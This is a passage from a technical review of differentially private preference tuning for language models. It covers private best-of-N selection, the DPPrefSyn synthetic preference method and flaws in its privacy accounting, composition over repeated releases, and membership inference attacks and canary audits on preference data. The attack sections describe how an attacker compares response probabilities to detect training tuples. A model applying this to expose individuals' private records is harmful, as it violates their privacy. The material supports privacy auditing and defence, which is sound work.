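Changing one tuple changes each score by at most Δ. This changes the exponential for the chosen candidate by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), and the sum over all candidates by at most the same factor. The probability of choosing that candidate therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as differential privacy with δ = 0 requires.

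For four responses with scores of 0.3, 1.9, −0.5 and 1.1, and with Δ = 0.1, PrivBoN returns the best response 98% of the time at ε = 1 but only 41% of the time at ε = 0.1.

Each answer uses more of the privacy budget, because generating it requires querying a reward model that isn't private. By sequential composition, 100 answers at ε = 0.1 each add up to ε = 10. Cho and Sun's method uses the budget only once, during training.

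The more serious difficulty is finding a Δ that holds for every prompt, every response and every possible change of one tuple. Jain and colleagues assume a value without deriving one for any of their reward models. In the worst case, changing one tuple could move a score across its whole range. At ε = 1, the best candidate would then be at most 1.65 times as likely to be selected as the worst, so the selection would be close to random. DP-SGD avoids the problem because clipping limits each tuple's influence regardless of how the model behaves.

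The "without regret" in the title refers to a benefit of noise unrelated to privacy. The more candidates a reward model ranks, the more likely it is that the winner has a high score only by mistake. Random noise makes the selection rely less on small differences in score. Jain and colleagues prove that, up to a certain amount, the noise needed for privacy is noise a developer should want anyway. In their example, with Δ = 0.1, this holds for any ε above about 0.8 per answer. The threshold depends on how well the reference model covers good answers, which developers can't measure. If ε is well above the threshold, the developer has to add more noise than privacy requires to get the full benefit.

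The second method, PrivITP, is meant to work without knowing that threshold. It uses noisy scores to accept or reject candidates one at a time and stops at the first acceptance. The privacy loss depends on how many candidates it rejects, so accepting one early leaves more of the privacy budget for later questions. In one test this let the system answer about three times as many questions, but the total budget was ε = 50, which is far too large to offer meaningful protection.

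The next table shows how much selection from 4,096 candidates changed the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on school mathematics problems. Each change is a percentage of the model's accuracy without selection.

| Reward model | Best-of-N without noise | PrivBoN | PrivITP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oasst (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.2% | +0.3% | +0.8% |
| Gemma (2 billion) | −1.9% | +1.2% | +1.7% |
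| Llama (3 billion) | +7.6% | +6.9% | +7.5% |
| Armo (the largest) | +6.5% | +5.8% | +6.6% |

Noise prevented harm from the two weakest reward models and made little difference to the others. On multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry, it sometimes had a larger negative effect, and with Armo the gain fell from 8.4% to 3.4% under PrivBoN. These results don't establish how much accuracy is lost at a given ε, because Jain and colleagues chose the amount of noise that gave the best accuracy and had no measured Δ to convert that amount into a privacy guarantee.

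The results do matter for Cho and Sun's method, though, because a linear head trained with noise is a weak reward model, and best-of-N with thousands of candidates might exploit its mistakes in the same way. Adding Gumbel noise to the private head's scores could guard against this. Since the head is already private, a developer could set the amount of Gumbel noise for quality alone, without knowing Δ or using any more of the privacy budget.

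## Synthetic preference data made from private tuples

Best-of-N selection with a private reward model requires generating several answers to every user question. DPPrefSyn, a method Gao and Yang presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, does the selection once, in advance. It uses small private reward models to pick better and worse answers to public prompts. A developer can then train a language model on the resulting synthetic preference dataset in the ordinary way, without adding noise.

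### From real tuples to synthetic ones

The method has five steps.

1. An embedding model turns the prompt and one response, joined into a single text, into a list of 1,024 numbers. DPPrefSyn does this for both responses in a tuple and subtracts the rejected response's list from the preferred one's.
2. A private version of principal component analysis (PCA) finds the 20 directions along which these differences vary most. Each difference shrinks to 20 numbers.
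3. A private version of k-means, which groups points around movable centres, sorts the tuples into five clusters.
4. DP-SGD trains a linear reward head with 20 weights on each cluster, using the Bradley-Terry loss.
5. A language model writes five answers to each public prompt. DPPrefSyn draws one of the five heads at random, in proportion to the cluster sizes, and scores the answers with it. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response.

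DPPrefSyn discards the pair if the two scores in step 5 differ by less than 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.5 means about 62% of annotators would agree with the choice.

Step 1 uses subtraction because, in the linear reward model, the gap between two scores depends only on the difference between the responses' features. Both texts in the bus driver's tuple begin with the same question, so much of the medical history should cancel out, leaving the contrast between a cautious answer and a breezy one. Annotators who value caution should produce differences that point in similar directions, so Gao and Yang expect the clusters to correspond to tastes.

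They tested this with simulated annotators. GPT-4 answered each prompt once for a primary school child and once for a PhD student, and each simulated annotator preferred one style. The clusters separated the two groups with about 95% purity. But this was an easy case because the two groups had exactly opposite tastes and the clustering ran without noise.

### What carries over from the private data

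The synthetic dataset depends on the private tuples only through the PCA directions, the five heads and the five cluster sizes. If all of these are private, step 5 is post-processing, so the developer can publish the dataset, train any number of models on it or use it with future training methods without increasing ε. Gao and Yang used their data for supervised fine-tuning and DPO on four language models, and used the heads directly as a reward for PPO. Each DP-SGD run on the real tuples would have used more of the privacy budget.

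DPPrefSyn takes its prompts from public datasets, whereas the method of Yu and colleagues imitates private prompts. It uses 52,000 Alpaca instructions written by an OpenAI model, about 74,000 prompts from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, and BBC news articles for summarisation. Neither the model that writes the answers nor the model trained on the result receives private prompts such as the bus driver's question. For each public prompt, the private data can influence only which two of the five answers form the pair, and in which order. Membership tests on the resulting models did barely better than guessing.

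The guarantee requires the developer to choose the public prompts without consulting the private ones. If the developer noticed many questions about lithium in the private prompts and then looked for public prompts on the same topic, that choice would leak a little information.

### The budget at ε = 4

For OpenAssistant at ε = 4, Gao and Yang divide the budget as follows.

| Use of the private tuples | ε |
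|---|---|
| PCA | 0.5 |
| Clustering | 0.5 |
| Five reward heads | 3 |
| Cluster sizes | none assigned |

Each of the five heads gets the full ε = 3 because Gao and Yang apply parallel composition to the separate clusters. The smallest cluster determines how much noise all the heads need. Opacus calculates the sampling rate as the batch size divided by the number of records, so a batch of four takes a larger share of a small cluster and exposes each tuple more. Gao and Yang therefore drop any cluster with less than a ninth of the data, which means fewer than 1,575 of the 14,167 tuples.

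With a noise multiplier of 0.566 and 20 weights, the noise vector is about 2.5 times the clipping length, while the four gradients in a batch add up to at most 4 times that length. When Jiang and colleagues trained 3 billion parameters, the noise vector was about 300 times as long as the largest possible signal. Gao and Yang, like Cho and Sun, avoid this problem by training very few numbers on the private data.

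The clustering is cruder. Humphries, Lin and Yekhanin explain in *PE-means* that private k-means methods usually sum the data points directly, so the noise has to grow with the range of values a point could take. Gao and Yang use the version in the open-source library diffprivlib. By the formula in IBM's *Source code for diffprivlib.models.k_means* (2019), a privacy budget of 0.5 on this dataset allows only two updates of the cluster centres, which start at random positions.

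That code also appears to contain an accounting error. It divides the budget between a noisy count for each cluster and a noisy sum for each of the 20 coordinates, but it returns the two shares in the wrong order. Each coordinate gets 1.59 units instead of 1, and the count gets 1 instead of 1.59. The total is 32.9 units instead of 21.6, which raises a nominal ε of 0.5 to 0.76.

This error may do no harm when a tuple is added or removed. The library assumes that one tuple can shift a sum by the full width of the permitted range, which is twice the true maximum for adding or removing a tuple if the range is centred on zero. The error matters when a tuple is replaced by another in the same cluster, because that can shift the sum by the full width. The library also warns of extra leakage if the user lets it compute the range from the data, and Gao and Yang don't report how they set the range.

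### Cluster sizes without noise

Gao and Yang call the cluster sizes in step 5 a "DP histogram", but their published algorithm adds no noise to them and their privacy proof doesn't include them as a use of private data. The clustering budget doesn't cover them either. IBM's code adds noise to the counts when it moves the centres, then assigns every tuple to its nearest centre without noise. Counting those assignments uses the private tuples again, so it isn't post-processing. The proof therefore has a gap, unless Gao and Yang's own code adds noise that the paper leaves out.

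The gap is small for the random draws. The published dataset was made with 52,000 draws based on the exact cluster sizes, but the sizes themselves are not published. If the five clusters are equally large, replacing one tuple changes two of the probabilities by 1/14,167 each, and even an observer who saw every draw would learn little. A Gaussian approximation gives a privacy loss of about ε = 0.13 at the paper's δ.

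Dropping small clusters is a more serious flaw, because it also depends on the exact sizes. If a cluster has exactly 1,575 tuples and the bus driver's is one of them, replacing it with a tuple from elsewhere can cause the whole cluster to be dropped. A different head would then judge about 5,800 of the public prompts, which could be easy to notice. The noise in the centres makes this unlikely, but it would have to happen less than once in about 14,000 runs to stay within the paper's δ.

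The developer can fix this by adding Laplace noise of scale 20 to each cluster size. This uses ε = 0.1 of the privacy budget, even under replacement, and typically changes the size of a cluster of 1,575 by less than 2%. The developer would then use the noisy sizes to drop clusters and draw heads, and leave a margin for error in the assumed minimum size.

### When one replacement changes two clusters

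Parallel composition across the clusters holds when a tuple is added or removed, but replacing a tuple can change two clusters. Even flipping the label can change two clusters, because it reverses the sign of all 20 numbers and may bring the tuple closer to a different centre.

Guerra-Balboa, Miranda-Pascual and colleagues (2023), in *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions*, show that the usual rule can fail under replacement. Their counterexample is a set of programs that each print the exact size of one part of a dataset. Each program alone has ε = 0 under replacement. Run together on separate parts, they have no finite ε, because moving one record from one part to another changes two of the printed numbers. DPPrefSyn has almost exactly this problem with its cluster sizes.

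They also prove that, for this kind of split, if each program is private under replacement on the full dataset and uses only its own part, the total ε is the sum of the two largest values, not the single largest. Two heads at ε = 3 each would give a total of 6. If the data is split by position, the total is just the largest value, because a replacement tuple stays in the same part as the original. This applies to Gao and Yang's DP-SGD baseline, which uses half of the tuples for fine-tuning and half for DPO.

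For the heads, the failure raises ε by no more than the usual conversion from add/remove to replacement, which would double ε from 3 to 6 even if both tuples fell in the same cluster. With Gaussian noise, changing clusters is the milder case, because two gradient sums each move by at most C, for a combined distance of at most 1.41C, whereas a swap inside a single cluster can move one sum by 2C. With the cluster sizes repaired, ε = 4 is a reasonable add/remove figure for the whole method, and the general guarantee under replacement is ε = 8, plus twice the ε that the repair adds.

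### Win rates above non-private tuning

To test the data, Gao and Yang fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the preferred synthetic answers, then ran DPO on the synthetic pairs. These are the win rates at ε = 2 with synthetic answers written by LLaMA-7B-chat, measured the same way as for their DP-SGD baseline.

| Data | Untrained | Real pairs, no privacy | Synthetic pairs, fine-tuning only | Synthetic pairs, fine-tuning and DPO |
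|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 2.1% | 8.2% | 9.1% | 11.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 12.1% | 38.7% | 55.2% | 56.5% |
| TL;DR | 11.6% | 64.5% | 62.5% | 68.5% |

On all three datasets, training on the private synthetic data beat non-private training on the real data. On HH-RLHF, it beat private training on the real pairs by more than 19 points. Removing the noise in the heads raised the HH-RLHF figure only to 57.5%, so the noise had little effect.

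A private copy of a dataset can't normally be more useful than the original, so the extra quality must come from another source. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers raises Pythia from 12.1% to 55.2% on HH-RLHF, and DPO adds only 1.3 points. During fine-tuning, Pythia mostly learns to imitate LLaMA-7B-chat, which Meta had already tuned to be a good assistant. Gao and Yang give the same explanation for the large gain from fine-tuning.

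The heads seem to help. DPO added 6 points on TL;DR, and the final score there rose from 67.5% at ε = 0.5 to 72.2% without noise, which suggests that more accurate heads choose better pairs. They may be learning something quite simple, since the preferred answer is the longer one in all five OpenAssistant examples that the paper prints. One preferred answer gives a nonsensical reason why 4/16 equals 1/4, that "the numerator (4) is equal to 1/4", but the rejected answer stops before explaining anything.

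### The model that writes the answers

Gao and Yang also tried two newer models as generators, which write the candidate answers. The table shows results on OpenAssistant at ε = 4.

| Model being trained | Private training on real pairs | Synthetic pairs, Qwen-3-4B-Instruct answers | Synthetic pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 54.9% | 86.5% | 51.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 30.1% | 36.2% | 36.0% |
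| Llama-3-8B | 45.8% | 60.3% | 42.3% |

For Qwen-3-4B, switching the generator changed the win rate by almost 35 points, while removing all the privacy noise changed it by less than one point. When Llama generated the answers, the synthetic data did worse than private training on the real pairs for two of the three models. Gemma did about equally well with either generator, perhaps because it was too weak to benefit from the better one.

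Similarity between the generator and the trained model may explain part of Qwen's 86.5%, since Qwen-3-4B was trained on answers from a related model that its developer had already tuned. But similarity can't explain all of it, because Llama-3-8B improved more with Qwen's answers than with those from its own related model.

DPPrefSyn makes it easy to use a strong generator, and a developer choosing a method can fairly count that as an advantage. The results show that good synthetic answers beat the answers in OpenAssistant, some of which are mediocre by current standards, but they don't support a general claim that synthetic pairs beat real ones.

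### Two controlled comparisons

In an appendix, Gao and Yang use two tests to respond to the objection that better prompts or better answers explain their results. Both tests used OpenAssistant at ε = 4 with LLaMA-7B-chat as the generator.

The first test replaced the Alpaca prompts with OpenAssistant prompts, which were treated as public. DPPrefSyn's win rate fell from 11.9% to 10.4%, still well above the 6.1% for private training on the real pairs. The second test gave that baseline better responses to train on. LLaMA-7B-chat wrote new responses to each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the baseline was trained on the resulting pairs with DP-SGD. This raised the baseline's win rate from 6.1% to 9.5%.

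Gao and Yang conclude that neither prompts nor answers fully account for the advantage, but by the second test, the answers account for 3.4 of the 5.7 points. The gap narrowed further when the two tests were combined. With the same prompts and generator, DPPrefSyn scored 10.4% and the improved baseline 9.5%. That difference could be due to chance, since scores for this task typically varied by 0.5 to 1 point between random seeds.

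Much of the rest may come from the number of prompts. With 10,000 Alpaca prompts instead of 52,000, DPPrefSyn scored 9.6%. The method's ability to add public prompts without using more of the privacy budget is a strength, but it doesn't show that the method learns people's preferences more accurately. Gao and Yang also didn't repeat these tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the generator with which their method sometimes lost.

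The most informative control would use no private data. A developer could have the same generator answer the same public prompts, choose the preferred answer at random and fine-tune on it, which gives perfect privacy (ε = 0). The paper's results for ε = 0 come from the untrained model instead, so they don't show how much of the improvement required private tuples.

### Prompts with no public counterpart

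Using public prompts saves privacy budget but loses the subjects people asked about in private. Gao and Yang argue that this matters little because a person's underlying preferences stay the same from one prompt to the next. A head that has learned from private questions to favour clear answers can then reward clarity in answers to public ones.

That is plausible for tone, length and clarity, but much less so for medical or legal judgement, where the better answer often depends on a fact. An annotator might prefer the cautious answer to the bus driver because valproate can cause drowsiness and the driver carries children. A head with 20 weights might learn from this to score answers with warnings higher, even when the prompt asks for a camping packing list. It has too few weights to encode which drugs affect driving. DPO on the real tuple would at least train the model on the right answer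 to the driver's question.

The published tests don't measure this kind of loss. Alpaca and OpenAssistant both contain general requests to an assistant, and PKU-SafeRLHF covers mostly the same topics as HH-RLHF. The largest mismatch was between Reddit posts and BBC articles, but both were used for summarisation.

Some specialised prompts are public, such as medical exam questions and posts on legal advice forums. A developer could also ask a language model to write questions from a standard list of medicines or types of court case, which uses none of the privacy budget if nobody consults the private data to make the list. Neither source would necessarily include the untidy combinations of details in real people's questions, such as lithium, failing kidneys and a school bus. The generator must also be able to write at least one good answer, because the heads can't improve on the best of the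 five.

Part of the privacy budget could instead go to generating private synthetic prompts, as Yu and colleagues do, with DPPrefSyn's heads used to judge the answers. With a total of ε = 4, for example, each part could have ε = 2. This would bring the synthetic questions closer to the real ones, but Wang, Shi and colleagues warn in *RewardDS* that private synthetic data contains many flawed examples. They have fields such as healthcare and finance in mind, and found that the usual filters, which compare wording or embeddings, don't deal with the problem well.

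In specialised fields such as medicine, a developer could also skip the synthetic dataset and use the private heads to rank several answers to each patient's actual question, as in Cho and Sun's method. The heads would then work with real prompts, but the model would again have to generate several answers every time.

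## What the guarantee does not cover, and what attacks measure

A tuple-level ε limits what one training procedure can reveal about one tuple. The bus driver's question about lithium also goes through several other stages, most of which the limit doesn't cover.

| Stage | What happens to the driver's text | Does the training ε apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The server stores the chat and an annotator reads it | No |
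| Pretraining | The model may learn a forum post in which the driver told the same story | No |
| Supervised tuning | The model learns to write the preferred answer | Only if this stage is private and its ε counts towards the total |
| Private preference training | DP-SGD limits the tuple's effect | Yes |
| Evaluation | A judge model may read held-out prompts and answers | No |
| Use | The driver types a follow-up question | No |
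| Next training run | The developer trains on the tuple again | Yes, but the new ε adds to the old one |

The guarantee does not cover the server's logs. Lin and colleagues note in their November 2026 survey of privacy in personal AI agents that releasing a private reward head doesn't hide the raw records from whoever trained it.

Jiang and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't cover information that the starting model already holds from earlier training. The makers of some open models don't fully disclose their tuning data, so Jiang and colleagues can't rule out that their starting models had already been trained on parts of the public datasets used in the experiments. Their comparison of methods is still fair, because every method started from the same model. But if the driver's story turned up in a finished model, it might not have come from the private training run.

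Developers can easily overlook the privacy risk in evaluation. Gao and Yang had GPT-4o judge their models' answers, which is harmless with public test data. A developer who did the same with held-out user chats would send those chats, including any medical questions, to another company.

Private training also does not protect the prompts that people type into the finished model. If the driver later reports that valproate causes drowsiness at the wheel, the model processes the full message and the server may store it. If the driver then rates the answer, the message may become part of a new tuple.

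### A reference model that has already seen the tuples

In Cho and Sun's method, the reward head's guarantee extends to the chosen answers by post-processing only if neither the reference model nor the frozen backbone has learned from the private tuples. Lin and colleagues state the same condition.

A common training recipe breaks this condition. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on all the preferred responses, including the cautious answer to the bus driver, without adding noise, then uses it as the reference model and trains a reward head at ε = 1. With best-of-N at N = 1, the head has only one response to score, so the user gets an answer from a model trained on the driver's tuple without any privacy protection.

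The stated ε can then be far too low. Suppose the reference model, given the start of the driver's question, completes the recorded answer with probability 0.9, but would have done so with probability one in a million without the tuple. The ratio is 900,000, which requires an ε of at least 13.7. A larger N gives the head more answers to choose from but doesn't remove what the reference model has memorised.

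A backbone tuned on the same tuples also breaks the guarantee for the head. In a batch of 64 with a clipping length of 1, replacing the driver's tuple should change the sum of the clipped gradients by at most 2, and DP-SGD adds enough noise to hide that change. If the backbone learned from the driver's tuple, replacing it changes the features of all 64 records, and the sum could change by as much as 128. This can happen in every batch, including those that don't contain the driver's tuple. The actual change would probably be much smaller, but the privacy proof doesn't limit it.

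DPO has the same weakness, since training starts from the reference model's weights. Using PrivSFT for the earlier stage wouldn't help, because it protects only the label.

A developer can avoid the problem by starting from a public model that predates the private data, or by tuning the reference model with differential privacy and adding that stage's ε to the total. For example, ε = 1 for supervised tuning and ε = 1 for the reward head give a total of 2. Companies that regularly update an assistant need to be especially careful, because the obvious starting point is the previous version, which may have learned from many of the same tuples.

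### Choosing settings on private data

Keeping the best of several private runs adds a privacy loss that published values of ε usually don't include. For example, if two learning rates perform almost equally well, the driver's tuple could determine which one is kept.

For their DP-SGD baseline, Gao and Yang searched over four clipping lengths and six learning rates, or 24 possible combinations. They don't report any privacy loss for the search. If every combination had a full run at ε = 4 on the same tuples, basic composition would give a total ε of 96.

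That total overstates the privacy loss when the developer releases only the winning model. Lin and colleagues describe private selection, which stops the search after a random number of tries and releases only the best candidate. If each run has privacy ε with δ = 0, the total is at most 2ε or 3ε, depending on the version of the method. For runs at ε = 4, this means at most 8 or 12, however many tries the search makes. DP-SGD has a positive δ, so ε rises somewhat further and δ grows roughly in proportion to the average number of tries. The scores that rank the candidates must also be computed with differential privacy if they come from private tuples.

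Tuning hyperparameters causes no additional privacy loss if it uses only public data. A developer with confidential medical chats could tune on the public HH-RLHF dataset and then train once on the chats. Jiang and colleagues avoided the additional loss by not tuning at all, which probably hurt their DP-SGD results.

### A new model every month

Suppose a developer retrains its model every month at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, and the driver's tuple stays in the dataset. Under basic sequential composition, the ε values add up across the training runs, and so do the δ values.

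| Monthly releases | Total ε | Total δ | Highest belief starting from 10%, ignoring δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.00001 | 23% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.00003 | 69% |
| 6 | 6 | 0.00006 | 98% |
| 12 | 12 | 0.00012 | over 99.9% |

The ε of 1 is correct for each monthly release, but the guarantee is much weaker against someone who keeps all twelve models. The developer should therefore publish the cumulative ε as well as the monthly one.

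Basic composition overstates the privacy loss for Gaussian noise. If each month's training behaves like a single addition of Gaussian noise, the exact formula gives a total of about ε = 4 for the year, with δ still at 0.00001. An observer who starts out 10% confident in a guess about a tuple could then become 86% confident. Keeping the whole year at ε = 1 would take about 3.5 times as much noise in every release.

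The developer could instead use each tuple in only one month's run and continue training from the previous private model. Parallel composition would then keep each tuple at ε = 1 under add/remove. But Lin and colleagues cite a result showing that this rule can fail when δ is positive and the data change in response to earlier outputs. A chatbot's data change in this way because people write their next prompts in reply to what the model told them.

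Deleting a tuple prevents further privacy loss but doesn't reverse earlier loss. If the driver deletes the chat after three releases, the total stays at 3, because people may already have copies of those models. Lin and colleagues also note that asking for consent again doesn't reset the total. They cite evidence that attackers can more easily identify a deleted record when they can compare the models from before and after its removal. With private training, the limit of 3 covers that comparison too, as long as the developer retrains on a fixed schedule. An unscheduled release just after the driver's request could itself reveal that somebody had deleted data.

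### What a model learns from everyone else

A private model can still help someone make an accurate guess about a person. Suppose a clinic tunes a model on tuples from 5,000 Parkinson's patients who take a dopamine agonist, and 750 of them describe compulsive gambling or shopping. The model learns that about 15% of people on the drug have this problem. An insurer knows that the software engineer from the earlier example takes the drug and had put the risk at 2%. After questioning the model, it raises its estimate to 15% and charges the engineer more. (These figures are invented.)

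Differential privacy doesn't count this as a breach, because the insurer would have learned the same thing without the engineer's tuple. If the engineer is one of the 750, leaving that tuple out changes the figure from 15% to 14.98%, which would have made no practical difference to the premium.

A release at ε = 1 can multiply an observer's odds by at most 2.7 if the observer already knows every other tuple in the dataset, and so has nothing left to learn about the drug in general. The insurer's odds could rise by more, from 1:49 to 3:17 (a factor of 8.6), because the insurer learned about the drug from the other 4,999 patients.

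A definition that ruled out such guesses would also rule out most useful learning. For example, the same pattern would let the model warn the engineer to watch for signs of gambling. A rule about what insurers may use would address the harm to the engineer better than more noise in training. Noise is the right remedy when the pattern comes from only a few people, such as one family, who need a guarantee that covers all their tuples together.

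Tests for leakage have to separate these two kinds of knowledge. Jiang and colleagues did this by subtracting the part of their attacker's success that came from general knowledge of people's tastes. For ordinary DPO, the attacker still had an advantage of 7 to 10 percentage points on each of their three datasets.

### An attack on preference tuples

*Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2024) presents a membership inference attack for preference data. For each response in a tuple, the attacker divides its probability under the tuned model by its probability under a reference model. The tuple's score is the ratio for the preferred response minus the ratio for the rejected one.

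If training doubled the probability of the cautious answer to the bus driver and halved that of the breezy one, the score would be 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. A similar tuple outside the training data might score 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2. This score suits DPO well because DPO directly increases the gap between the two responses.

The results below give the area under the ROC curve as a percentage, where guessing scores 50.

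| Model | Data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Stack Exchange answers | 93.2 | 52.2 |
| GPT-2 | Stack Exchange answers | 89.9 | 51.5 |
| Mistral-7B | IMDB film reviews | 55.6 | 51.3 |
| GPT-2 | IMDB film reviews | 77.1 | 54.9 |

The film-review task only required a positive tone. Mistral-7B could distinguish preferred reviews from rejected ones more than 90% of the time after a fifth of its first pass through the data, so it could gain little from memorising individual tuples. Judging technical answers is harder, and on that task DPO left much clearer evidence of the training tuples in the model.

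The low scores for PPO apply only to the tuned language model. The reward model learns directly from the tuples, and Feng and colleagues didn't attack it, so their results don't show that it is safe to release.

The attack requires response probabilities from both the target model and the reference model, which is realistic for open models but harder for many commercial ones. The reference doesn't have to be an exact match. When Feng and colleagues used the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OpenLLaMA as references for each other, the scores on Stack Exchange fell only from 91–93 to 86–88. They didn't test any models trained with differential privacy.

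### Scores for privately trained models

Gao and Yang used this attack on models tuned with OpenAssistant. They took 1,000 training tuples and 1,000 held-out ones, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

| Model | DP-SGD, ε = 4 | Real tuples, no privacy | Synthetic data, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 70.2 | 73.5 | 50.6–51.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62.9 | 65.4 | 50.5–50.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 62.0 | 70.1 | 50.5 |

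They conclude that DP-SGD doesn't sufficiently protect against membership inference, while their synthetic data makes the attack little better than guessing. DP-SGD reduced the attack's score by 8 points for Llama but by only 2 to 3 points for the other two models. Standard deviations across seeds range from 1.2 to 2.6 points, so only Llama's drop is clear.

A score of 70 is compatible with the guarantee, which at ε = 4 allows a test for a single tuple to score as high as 98. The limit for this experiment is higher still, because comparing a training tuple with a different, unused one amounts to a replacement. To guarantee a score of at most 70, a developer would need a replacement ε of about 0.85.

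The attack is also too weak for its score on a private model to be a good estimate of the remaining risk. Training without noise has no useful ε, yet the attack scored only 73.5 on the non-private Qwen model. Working backwards from the ceiling, we could conclude only that the replacement ε is at least 1.0.

### Could the test data explain the scores?

A membership test is fair only if the training tuples and the held-out tuples are otherwise alike. If the training set contained more pairs with one obviously better answer, a model that generalises well would score higher on it than on the held-out tuples without having memorised anything.

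Gao and Yang don't report a check for this. They also don't explain why they list only 712 test examples for OpenAssistant but used 1,000 held-out test examples in the attack. The extra examples may have come from another part of the dataset, or some may have appeared more than once.

Shared conversations could also inflate the scores. OpenAssistant consists of conversation trees, in which one message can have several replies, so several tuples may share a prompt. If the held-out tuples came from separate trees, only the training tuples would have closely related tuples in the training data. The attack would then partly detect the whole group of related tuples, for which the guarantee is weaker than ε = 4.

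The near-50 scores for synthetic data are some evidence against a simple difference in text between the two sets. If one set had longer answers, for example, a model tuned on synthetic data might also have scored the sets differently. But those models learned from other prompts and answers, so they might not respond to a difference that affects the scores of a model trained on OpenAssistant. A better experiment would set aside 1,000 randomly chosen conversation trees before training and use their tuples as the comparison.

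### Why 50 is not proof of safety

An attack's average score can be close to chance even when a few people are badly exposed. Suppose an attack identifies 10 of 1,000 training tuples with certainty and guesses on the other 990. Its area under the curve is 0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × 100 = 50.5, about the same as the scores for synthetic data. The 10 exposed tuples might well be the unusual ones, such as the record of a school bus driver with failing kidneys.

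Gao and Yang report only the area under the ROC curve. Counting the training tuples the attack identifies at a low false positive rate would reveal this problem. At a rate of 0.1%, random guessing would identify 1 of the 1,000 training tuples, and this attack would identify 11.

Another attack might also succeed where this one fails, so a score of 50 is consistent with privacy but doesn't prove it. The stronger reason to trust synthetic preference data is that the private text never reaches the language model and that a privacy proof, once the developer has repaired its gaps, limits what can pass through the reward heads.

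### Audits with planted records

A privacy audit uses an attack to test the ε that a developer claims. The auditor adds invented records, called canaries, to the training data and keeps a similar set out. They then attack the trained model and calculate the smallest ε that could explain how well the attack separates the two sets. If this lower limit is clearly above the claimed ε, the code or the privacy accounting contains an error. If it is below, the claim may be true, but the audit doesn't prove it.

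*Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) describes such an audit of GPT-2 small, trained privately on the Enron emails at ε = 4 and ε = 8. The lower limit was mostly above 1 when training updated all the model's weights, but was sometimes 1 or lower with low-rank adaptation. These results show detectable leakage within the guarantee, but not whether the remaining gap exists because the proof assumes a stronger attacker than the auditor or because the auditor's attack was poor.

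Auditing becomes harder as privacy gets stronger. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025), a study of image models, specially designed canaries worked better than ordinary ones at larger privacy budgets. At ε = 1 the improvement was inconsistent, which the paper attributes mainly to the noise weakening the signal that audits rely on. A low audit result at ε = 1 could therefore reflect good privacy or an audit with too little power.

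In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026), Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues have a language model write the canaries. They prompt it for emails and raise the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. The resulting emails are strange enough to have a detectable effect on the model trained on them, but still resemble real messages. In experiments with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, they added 3,000 canaries to the Enron training data and used 3,000 as controls. Because the canaries contain no private information, the auditor can read them freely and insert some several times to test how well repeated secrets are protected.

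They also audit synthetic data by fine-tuning a second model on it and testing that model for the original canaries. Small traces spread over many synthetic texts can add up in the second model's weights, even if no single text resembles a canary. This audit detected more than earlier audits that compared pairs of neighbouring words. The main results are for models trained without differential privacy, so they don't show that private synthetic data leaks to the same extent.

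Gao and Yang tested synthetic data in a similar way, by attacking models trained on it, but they did not use canaries designed to be easy to detect. A suitable canary for their method would be a tuple with a very unusual preference, because the private data can influence the synthetic pairs only through the preferences the reward heads learn.

Mitchell and colleagues worked with emails, but their approach would also work for preference data. An auditor could invent several thousand prompts, each with two answers and a label chosen by coin flip, and pick at random which tuples to include in training. Random selection would remove the concern that training and test text differ systematically. Including some tuples once would test the protection of a single record, and including others eight times would test the protection of someone with eight tuples, like the engineer.
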